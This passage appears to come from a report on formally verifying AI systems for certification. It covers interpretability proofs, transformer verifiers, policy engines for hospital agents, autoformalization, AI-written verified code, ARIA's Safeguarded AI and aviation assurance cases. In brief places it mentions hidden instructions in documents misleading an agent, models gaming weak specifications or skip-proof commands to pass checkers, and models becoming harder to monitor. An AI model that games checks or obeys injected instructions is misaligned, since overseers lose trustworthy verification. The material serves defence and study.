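Even a readable model can give a poor explanation. Suppose a decision tree for the gas alarm checks the pressure (A) first and then looks for gas (C). When A and C are both present, the path through the tree contains both, although C alone is sufficient, so the operator might waste time on the pressure. A tree with 10,000 branches is also too large to read in practice. And the apartment-price experiment showed that people can miss a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works.

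Formal methods and readable models can work well together. An additive model gives each feature a number of points and adds them up, so a program can calculate each feature's effect separately and find the smallest sufficient explanation without searching through combinations. Suppose a model flags patients who score at least 10, and one patient scores 16. Different values could lower her score by at most 1 point for blood pressure, 2 for age, 4 for oxygen level and 7 for temperature. Blood pressure and age can both vary without losing the flag, because together they could only lower the score to 13. Letting oxygen level vary too could lower it to 9, so the smallest sufficient explanation is oxygen level and temperature.

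*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) develops provable explanations for models in which a small neural network calculates each feature's points. A purely additive model, however, cannot represent a drug that lowers the risk for one group of patients and raises it for another. Developers can add terms for pairs of features, but each term makes the model harder to read and complicates the calculation.

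### Explaining the whole network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm that a network has learned. If they succeeded, their account could explain the network's general behaviour and shorten proofs about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network used in chatbots, to output the largest number in a list.

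There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. A researcher who knows that the network finds the largest number and then copies it can check those two operations separately, which takes far fewer steps. However, the researcher must assume the worst about any part of the weights that this explanation does not cover. Across 151 networks and 102 ways of constructing a proof, Gross and colleagues found that more accurate explanations led to stronger guarantees, but that small unexplained errors accumulated and weakened the shortest proofs. This is a serious obstacle for larger networks, which have many more parts to explain.

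Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two reasons are that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside, and that recent cases of unwanted behaviour need investigation. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring. However, they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence, and they do not prove that the text is faithful to the activity. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,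 described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if their positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, engineers could find the causes of many faults by reading the network directly. A certifier would still need a limit on what the remaining neurons could do, and knowing what a neuron usually responds to does not provide one.

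## What can be proved about language models and AI agents

Large language models now help with military planning, clinical work and the operation of infrastructure, and NSPM-11 pushes the US military to adopt the most advanced ones. Language models are much harder to verify than a glucose forecaster, which turns 14 numbers into one, because they take in almost any kind of text and return more text. Many also work as agents, which can take actions such as sending an email or changing a setting.

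Suppose a hospital uses an agent that answers nurses' questions, reads patients' records and orders drugs. Nobody can currently prove that the agent never gives harmful advice, but engineers can prove narrower statements about the software around the model.

### How far direct verification reaches

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different messages of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its output would have to try them all in the worst case.

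Verifiers that analyse the weights can cover many inputs at once, but transformers are difficult for them. One reason is attention, the calculation that sets how much each token influences the others. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, while attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, a verifier that uses linear bounds can choose either

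xy ≤ x or xy ≤ y

For x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the product is 0.09. The first bound gives 0.9, which is far too high, and the second gives 0.1. For other inputs the first bound is better. An earlier method always used the same one. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two:

xy ≤ (1 − α)x + αy

A computer then searches for the values of α between 0 and 1 that give the tightest final result. On six-layer transformers, this proved robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could handle, but took about 85 times as long. These transformers only classify reviews as positive or negative, and the proofs cover changes to only one word's numerical representation.

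In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent the input tokens change slightly. They certified this in 46 of 50 cases for changes of up to 0.001, but in only 20 of the 50 for changes of up to 0.002. The larger change is about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so none of these certificates covers replacing even one word.

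The certificates are also not full proofs, because part of the calculation relies on sampling. Zhang and colleagues tried 20 random changes, measured the largest effect and doubled it as a safety margin. An earlier version used a factor of 1.5, and two of its certificates turned out to be false.

Memory is also an obstacle to verifying today's leading models, which are far larger than GPT-2. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) calculate that one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 GB for its weights, and the verifier needs more memory for its own results. Dividing the weights between two processors reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks, but this is not enough to make verifying the largest models feasible.

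Another option is to change the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism inside GPT-2 with a short symbolic program and proves how it behaves on 1,280 specified prompts, but leaves the rest of GPT-2 unverified.

### Why "harmful advice" has no specification

A proof needs a formula for which outputs are harmful, so faster verifiers would not be enough. "Take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets" is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could be dangerous for someone who has already taken eight today. The text is the same in both cases, so no formula about the text alone can distinguish them. A formula that included the patient's condition would need facts she may not have typed.

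Even the simpler requirement that a model give the same advice when a patient rephrases her question is hard to state precisely. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), nobody has an adequate mathematical model of which changes to a text preserve its meaning. The paper predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters, but people would still have to specify those properties formally.

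A developer could use a second network to define harm, but as with the stop signs, the proof would show only that the two networks agree. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of a rare unsafe output rather than prove that it never occurs. This goal is more realistic for a chatbot, but it also requires a reliable way to tell which outputs are unsafe.

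### Rules on what an agent may do

The hospital can prove more about the agent's actions than about its advice, because the actions pass through ordinary software. To order a drug, the model sends a request to another program. The hospital can put a policy engine between the two to check every request against fixed rules. As with a safety monitor, the proof does not depend on the model, so it still holds if hidden instructions in a document mislead the agent.

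*OpenKedge* (2026) describes such an engine for agents that change infrastructure. Its rules use Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services that can check a request in under a millisecond. One rule stops an agent with a trust score below 0.8 from changing anything a person has changed in the past hour. This could keep the agent from undoing an operator's emergency correction. Engineers can prove that the engine enforces the rule, but not that an agent with a score of 0.85 should be exempt.

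Two actions can also be harmless separately and harmful together. The hospital's agent may need to read records and to email suppliers, but it must not email a supplier after reading a record, because it might include a patient's diagnosis. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine that keeps track of earlier actions, with a proof of the form

for every sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ: the resulting state is not a forbidden one

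The sequence of actions can be any length, so the proof works by induction. For the hospital, the engine would set a permanent marker when the agent reads a record and allow outside email only if the marker is absent. The engineer proves that the agent starts without having broken the rule and that no permitted action can break it. The rule therefore holds after any number of actions. In Tether, a language model writes the proof or suggests a counterexample, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof.

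This guarantee covers only the routes that the policy defines as outside email. If the agent can also write to a calendar that suppliers can read, a diagnosis could leak that way. The engine also cannot check whether a permitted order is sensible, since an order for the wrong drug at a normal dose might satisfy every rule.

Hospitals usually write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into code. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a language model translates instructions and policy documents into Cedar. Conventional software checks the syntax and looks for contradictions, and another language model judges whether the meaning is right. A policy that let every visitor order morphine could pass the conventional checks because it contains no contradiction. *AutoCedar* (2026) favours checking the policy separately against each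 reviewed requirement. This would catch the mistake if one of the requirements said who may order morphine.

### Checking answers against written rules

The same kind of translation can help with some of the agent's advice. Suppose a hospital rule says that a nurse may give morphine only if a doctor has approved it. A nurse asks the agent whether she may give it without approval, and the agent says yes. Software can translate the rule and the answer into logic, and a solver can then check whether they conflict. With G for "the nurse may give morphine" and A for "a doctor has approved it", the rule is

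if G, then A

The agent's answer makes G true and A false, so the solver rejects it. But if the software reverses the rule to "if A, then G", the same answer passes, because the reversed rule applies only when there is approval. The nurse would then get dangerous advice even though the solver made no logical error.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists this reversal among the common translation errors, along with using "not" wrongly, confusing "and" with "if", and confusing "some" with "all". The list draws partly on a study of 604,000 incorrect translations by students, so people make these mistakes too.

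Checking a translation into a formal language is harder than checking a proof. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) states that no automated system can confirm a translation with high certainty. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that a translation is wrong. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had language models translate Texas laws on transport and on parks and wildlife into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. After attempted repairs, rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times more drift in meaning than rules that passed.

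The check is therefore useful for deciding which rules a lawyer should read first, but the figure compares two groups of rules and does not measure what share of them the models got wrong. The two versions can also agree because the model made the same mistake both times. *FOL-Proof* (2026) reduces that risk by comparing the model's formula with one that conventional software derives from the sentence's grammar. This method is deliberately conservative, so it may reject some correct translations.

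Cost is less of an obstacle. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains a smaller model to translate policies, which makes each translation 5 to 20 times cheaper than with a leading model. A hospital with 200 rules could also pay experts to check every rule once, so the software would only have to translate each new answer.

### Code that comes with a proof

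Language models also write much of the software that hospitals and power companies use. An engineer can ask a model for a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. As with proof certificates, the engineer has to trust only the proof checker, not the model.

*A benchmark for vericoding* tested this in September 2025. Models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, a language in which a solver finds much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44.2% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 26.8% in Lean. These figures are now out of date. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Donaldson describes the leading models of late 2025 as a step change for formal proof. He had no experience with Lean, but with these models' help he quickly completed a sizeable proof about Turing machines.

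AI's ability to write formal proofs appeared first in mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, wrote Lean proofs good enough for a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how AI is now beginning to write proofs about real software.

AI could save a lot of work in verifying software, where proofs tend to be much longer than the programs. Donaldson gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler with about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of proof. Maintaining proofs is also laborious, and adding one feature to the seL4 kernel took about a person-year of new proof work. AI is becoming good at repairing proofs after such changes. Donaldson expects AI to help less with fully automatic methods such as model checking, because a language model cannot reduce the number of states a system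 can reach.

Cheap proofs make the specification the main place for mistakes. Ammann reports that a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that

decompress(compress(file)) = file

This guarantee is valuable because it rules out losing data. But a program that left every file at its original size would also satisfy it, so anyone who wants small files has to specify file size separately or measure it.

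A model rewarded for passing the checker may also exploit weak specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes checks for programs with no stated condition on their output, for conditions that are always true, and for commands that tell the verifier to skip a proof. Software can detect many of these tricks, but not a reasonable-looking condition that the customer did not intend, such as the limit on single insulin doses when the doctor meant an hourly total.

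Whoever reviews the specification therefore needs to know both the subject and the notation. Donaldson expects AI to let many more people use formal methods but expects fewer to have deep expertise, which could make good reviewers scarce as proofs become common.

His own project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. Its specification is unusually clear because a model computes the next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. The team can therefore try to prove that the fast, complicated server computes the same function as a simple definition. A proof could prevent errors introduced by the server, but not the model's own errors, such as recommending a fatal dose.

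### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI does to the world, not just about software. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

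The insulin monitor is a small example. Its world model is the formula for how far active insulin can lower glucose, its specification is that glucose stays at or above 70, and its proof shows that the specification holds if the formula is correct. For a power grid, the specification might limit the probability of a blackout to one in a million per day. An untrusted AI could propose a switching plan with a proof that it meets this limit, and a "gatekeeper" would carry out the plan only if the proof passed.

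The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally led. ARIA has since cancelled plans to develop specialised AI for the programme because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The agency moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof.

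ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects that share £22 million and include work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Keystone's funding comes from the same call. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA still hopes to extend it to energy, transport and medical devices as its tools mature.

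### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

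He thinks biology is even less promising. To prove that a new virus is harmless, engineers might have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Scientists who mapped one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

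One critic replied that Dickson was attacking a broader claim than the proposal makes. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it never makes certain listed pathogens, and that proof would not require simulating a body. This seems right, although the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Steve Omohundro, who has advocated provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, gave a more general reply in the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay. He argued that engineers do not have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter answered that this works for protecting a program from attack but not for proving that the program harms nothing else. That proof would require specifying every way the program could damage any other system on the internet, including through bugs nobody has found.

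*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes another way to make AI verifiable. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, extracted a readable program from it, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. But medical advice, unlike addition, has no exact definition, so this proof is little evidence that the hospital's agent could be verified the same way. The speaker would also make it illegal to build human-level AI without quantitative safety limits. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk from the same organisation, welcomes AI-written verified software but argues that it cannot replace other work on AI safety.

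Events since 2024 partly support both sides. Omohundro reported that experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and the step change that Donaldson describes supports that optimism. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help as much with models and specifications. The zlib and CompCert examples are not evidence against that doubt, because they involve files and programs that mathematics can describe exactly. ARIA's move to cybersecurity is also consistent with Dickson's view, although the agency attributes it to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to any failure to model physical systems.

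For physical systems, the realistic goal is a guarantee that depends on a few measurable assumptions. A grid operator can test how a transformer station responds to a change in load and keep checking during operation, but nobody can test or monitor everything a patient might do after reading a chatbot's answer.

Dickson also asks how a customer can know that a proof applies to the system she is using. Ammann's thesis treats this as an unsolved problem. A hospital that uses a language model over the internet cannot inspect the computer running it, and the supplier could change the model overnight. But the hospital can run the policy engine on its own computers, where an assessor can compare the installed rules with the ones in the proof.

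## Assembling and judging the certification evidence

A proof that an insulin network stays within its dose limit may be one of hundreds of documents that a manufacturer submits. The assessor needs to know which claim about the pump the proof supports, and what else must be true for that claim to hold. An assurance case sets this out in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The FDA has recommended one for infusion pumps since 2014.

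### An assurance case for an insulin network

The case starts from a top claim, such as "the dosing network is acceptably safe for adults with type 1 diabetes who use the pump at home". The manufacturer divides this into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1. For every history in the set X, the new dose plus the doses of the past hour come to at most 5 units | Proof about the network |
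| 2. The pump runs the network that the engineers verified | File comparison; tests on the pump's processor |
| 3. The pump never gives the network an input outside X | Proof about the conventional code that checks inputs |
| 4. Rejected inputs seldom leave patients without automatic dosing | Field data |
| 5. Five units an hour is a safe limit for these patients | Clinical data |
| 6. The doses keep glucose in a healthy range | Clinical trial |
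| 7. Patients notice the pump's alarms and respond correctly | Human-factors study |

The case also lists assumptions that the manufacturer relies on but does not establish here. For example, the manufacturer might assume that the glucose sensor is never wrong by more than 20 mg/dL.

All seven sub-claims have to hold, so the doubts about them add up. If dᵢ is the probability that sub-claim i is false, and the seven together really do imply the top claim, then

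probability that the top claim is false ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇

If the doubt about each sub-claim is 2%, the limit is 14%. Perfect proofs of sub-claims 1 and 3 would lower it only to 10%. A manufacturer that has already proved the dose limit would therefore gain more from a better clinical trial than from a second verifier.

The formula also does not account for missing sub-claims. This case has no sub-claim about hacking, for example, and no amount of evidence for the other seven would make up for that.

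### The ForMuLA trial

The best-documented attempt to prepare proofs about a neural network for a regulator is ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a joint trial by EASA and Collins Aerospace. It ended in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate so that they can replace a bearing when it is wearing out instead of on a fixed schedule.

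The network reads measurements from several consecutive time steps. It is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small set of weights at each position in the series. Its units are ReLUs. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published trained networks for this task along with test data and example properties, so outsiders can try to repeat the analysis.

The engineers wanted the estimate to be stable. If x₀ is a recorded series of measurements, then

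for every x in which the chosen readings differ from x₀ by at most δ: |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε

They also wanted the network to be monotonic, meaning that the estimated life must not increase if an indicator of wear, such as vibration, gets worse over the time window. A network that output 500 hours for every bearing would satisfy both properties but be useless. The public version of the problem therefore includes a third type of property, which requires the estimate to fall in an expected range when the inputs are in certain ranges.

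Proving stability around every possible series was too hard, so *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) proved local versions of such properties around the points of a test dataset. It combined an existing verifier with a two-step method. In the method, abstract interpretation, which computes safe overestimates of a network's outputs, can prove a property, while simulation searches for counterexamples.

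EASA concluded that the trial gave concrete evidence of how formal methods can support verification. The winner of the 2026 verification competition refuted 17 of the 62 properties in the public set. Some of those properties are demanding, changing between 2 and 16 readings at once, according to Ladner and colleagues. A developer who found 17 counterexamples in a real project would have to retrain the network or explain why each one is harmless.

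The trial's properties correspond to objectives in the concept paper that EASA issued in 2024:

| Evidence | Objective it supports | What the proof leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability proofs | LM-12: the model is stable throughout its operational design domain | Inputs far from the test points |
| Robustness proofs | LM-13: the model is robust in adverse conditions | Conditions that nobody has described numerically |
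| Monotonicity and if-then proofs | LM-10: the model's behaviour meets its requirements | Requirements that nobody has turned into properties |

The trial also used statistical methods to check data quality. Proofs about one trained network help little with objective LM-11, which concerns whether training gives similar results when the data or the random starting weights change slightly.

They also do not satisfy LM-04, which requires a limit on how much worse the model may perform in service than in training. EASA gives a formula from statistical learning theory. If N is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the type of network is, then with probability 1 − δ the gap is less than

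√((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

For d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 5%, this comes to 0.23. A network that made errors on 2% of its training examples would then be guaranteed only to have an error rate of 25% or less. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks and suggests deriving a limit from a large separate test set in the meantime.

### What the trial left open

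The argument is weakest where it goes from all inputs to a set of test points. Suppose a network has 20 readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and each proof covers changes of up to 0.05 in either direction in every reading. One proof covers at most 10⁻²⁰ of the input space, and a thousand cover at most 10⁻¹⁷. These figures exaggerate the problem, because no bearing would ever produce most of the readings in that space. But somebody still has to show that the proofs cover the readings a bearing could produce, and Kirov and colleagues left calculating how good their approximation is to future work.

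EASA's concept paper calls formal methods "promising" for robustness but says they appear limited to local evaluations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) makes a similar point about Reluplex. EASA also names the tools' scalability as a challenge and calls for research on models with more inputs.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, suggests starting with two kinds of network. The first has so little effect on safety that regulators can treat it as a black box and test it. The second has a few well-defined numerical inputs, so engineers might be able to show that it has no unintended behaviour, even for critical functions. He expects complex networks, such as those that process images, to fall short for now.

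His example of a simple network shows why the effort is worthwhile. Collins used the verifier Marabou to check a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. Marabou confirmed that the network always turned away, as intended, when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it also showed that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

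### Whether any authority has given credit

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which an authority gave certification credit for a formal proof about a learned component, that is, accepted the proof as satisfying a requirement for a product it approved. ForMuLA was a research contract and involved no product approval. The FAA project on cruising altitudes led to an agreed way to certify a network, but the published account describes testing and documentation. A manufacturer may have received credit confidentially, especially for a weapon.

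ForMuLA's results fed into MLEAP, a project that EASA had launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect and two partners. EASA planned to try the project's methods on air traffic speech recognition, drone collision avoidance and visual inspection for maintenance. EASA (2024) reports that the project's findings support its rulemaking. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite ForMuLA as an example of how formal methods could help companies meet the coming requirements. But in November 2025, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) stated that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

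The first manufacturer to seek credit will therefore have to negotiate how much proof is enough. The negotiation can start from the kinds of evidence that NASA (2024) identified as relevant and necessary for learned components in aircraft.

### Evidence for the verifier

An assessor who accepts a proof in place of other checks is trusting the program that produced it. In aviation, DO-330, published along with DO-178C, sets out how to qualify such tools. The strictest of its five levels, TQL-1, is for tools, such as flight-control code generators, that can introduce errors into the most critical software.

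A verifier can fail to detect an error but cannot introduce one into the aircraft, so it normally needs only TQL-5, which requires the user to specify what the tool must do in the project and test that it does. A verifier for level A or B software needs TQL-4 if the manufacturer also uses the proof to justify skipping other work, such as a separate set of tests. TQL-4 requires evidence from the tool's developer, which a university team may never have produced. The first issue of ED-324 will go no higher than level C, so TQL-5 would be enough for now if regulators apply the same scheme to machine learning.

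The tests for TQL-5 should include false properties, because a verifier that always returned "proved" would pass a test made up only of true ones. Even if a verifier correctly rejects 300 false properties, the formula for failure-free tests shows with 95% confidence only that it fails to reject fewer than about 1% of similar ones. That is a weak basis for a proof meant to cover cases that testing cannot. If the verifier also produced a proof certificate, the manufacturer would need to qualify only the program that checks the certificate.

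The tool must also read the property correctly. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's original file format had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. The new version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar. A manufacturer that uses the old format should test the parser too.

EASA's objective LM-03 requires developers to qualify the training environment if they want credit for it. One advantage of proving a property of the finished network, such as that it never exceeds the dose limit, is that the proof holds even if the training software had a bug.

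### Repeating the proof after a change

Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies, even if the new network behaves almost identically in tests. Other changes leave the proof valid but make it irrelevant. If an airline installs the bearing network on a helicopter, everything proved about the network is still true, but the helicopter's vibrations may fall outside the set of inputs the proof covers. EASA's concept paper requires an impact assessment before such reuse.

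The engineers do not always have to start again. In incremental verification, the verifier reuses work from the old proof. The two-unit network in the earlier example computed y = h₁ + h₂, and a verifier needed three cases to prove that y never exceeds 1.2. Suppose retraining changes the last layer to

y = 1.05h₁ + 1.02h₂

The verifier can go straight to the same three cases:

- h₁ and h₂ active: y = 2.07x₁ − 0.03x₂ − 1.02 ≤ 1.05
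- h₁ active, h₂ inactive: y = 1.05(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1.05
- h₁ inactive: y = 1.02h₂ ≤ 1.02

The property still holds, and the verifier did not have to search for useful splits. If one of the cases had failed, the verifier would have had to split it further or look for a counterexample. Reusing the splits saves the most work when the weights have changed only slightly.

Another approach bounds the difference between the two networks. If the old network never recommended more than 4.8 units and the new one never differs from it by more than 0.1 over the same inputs, the new one never recommends more than 4.9. This works only if the old proof left some room below the limit.

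A plan approved in advance, such as the FDA's change control plan, could require the manufacturer to repeat the proof before releasing a new network. For the insulin pump, the plan would fix the property, the input set, the verifier's version and the time limit before anyone trains the new network. It should also state that a timeout counts as a failure, because a manufacturer with a launch date will be tempted to treat "no counterexample found" as a pass.

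Proofs suit this arrangement better than tests do in one respect. Suppose a network that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test. If the manufacturer trains 20 such networks and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Reusing test data is also a problem because developers gradually adapt the network to those data. EASA warns that developers who return to training after the final test may need a new test set. Repeated attempts don't make a sound proof less valid, but a manufacturer that keeps retraining until the proof succeeds may end up with a network that doses too cautiously. The plan therefore also needs a test of how well the new version controls glucose.

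### Confirmation bias in assurance cases

Whoever writes an assurance case has usually been paid to reach its conclusion. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook other evidence.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though a safety case for the aircraft had recently been completed. In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the case largely as paperwork and missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

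Leveson's remedy is to start by trying to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Other researchers keep the assurance case but add "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence misleading. The case's author has to answer each defeater or record it as an open doubt. For the claim that 5 units an hour is safe, a defeater might be "the clinical data exclude people who exercise heavily".

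There is little experimental evidence on how well these remedies work. An author who can write a flattering argument can just as readily write defeaters that are easy to rebut, so the assessor, or a separate team that gains nothing from approval, should write some of the defeaters.

Formal proofs make the problem harder because a reader who would question a clinical study may hesitate to question a theorem. Yet any mistakes are likely to be in how somebody connected the theorem to the pump, and a reader needs little mathematics to find them.

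### An assessor's checks

An assessor can look for those mistakes in the following order.

1. **Is the proved network the deployed one?** This catches a proof about a network that nobody uses. Suppose engineers prove that doses stay below 4.98 units, then round the weights to fit the pump's memory. If rounding can change the output by 0.05, the device might recommend 5.03. The assessor should compare digital fingerprints of the two weight files and ask for a record of every conversion between them. EASA expects developers to need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that these conversions preserve the model's properties.

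2. **Does the property express the clause?** This catches a proof of something easier than the rule requires. Someone who did not write the property should translate it back into plain words. The assessor can also describe a few systems that would clearly break the rule and check that the property excludes them. The bearing network that always reports 500 hours would reveal that stability and monotonicity are not enough.

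3. **Is the input set the operational design domain?** This catches conditions in which people will use the system but the proof does not apply. A proof for bearing temperatures above −10°C would not cover a winter morning at −40. Werner and colleagues propose recording the domain in tables, which an assessor could compare with the input set line by line. For a collision-avoidance system, their method gave a more detailed domain than earlier definitions had, so a manufacturer's first attempt may well be incomplete. Combinations matter too. EASA wants performance evaluated for all pairs of domain parameters. With ten parameters divided into four ranges each, that means 720 combinations, out of more than a million for all ten together. A proof can cover the full million, but only if its input set includes them.

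4. **Is the property vacuous?** This catches a proof that succeeds because no input meets its conditions. The assessor should ask for an input that does and run it on the actual device. The device's output also shows how to write a false version of the property, which the verifier should reject.

5. **Who monitors the assumptions after release?** This catches a proof that remains valid while the world changes. Each assumption needs a named person, a measurement and a threshold for action. For the insulin pump, the manufacturer could compare sensor readings with blood tests every month, and suspend automatic dosing for any batch of sensors whose error exceeds 20 mg/dL. If the plan names no one who can order that suspension, the assessor should treat the assumption as unsupported.
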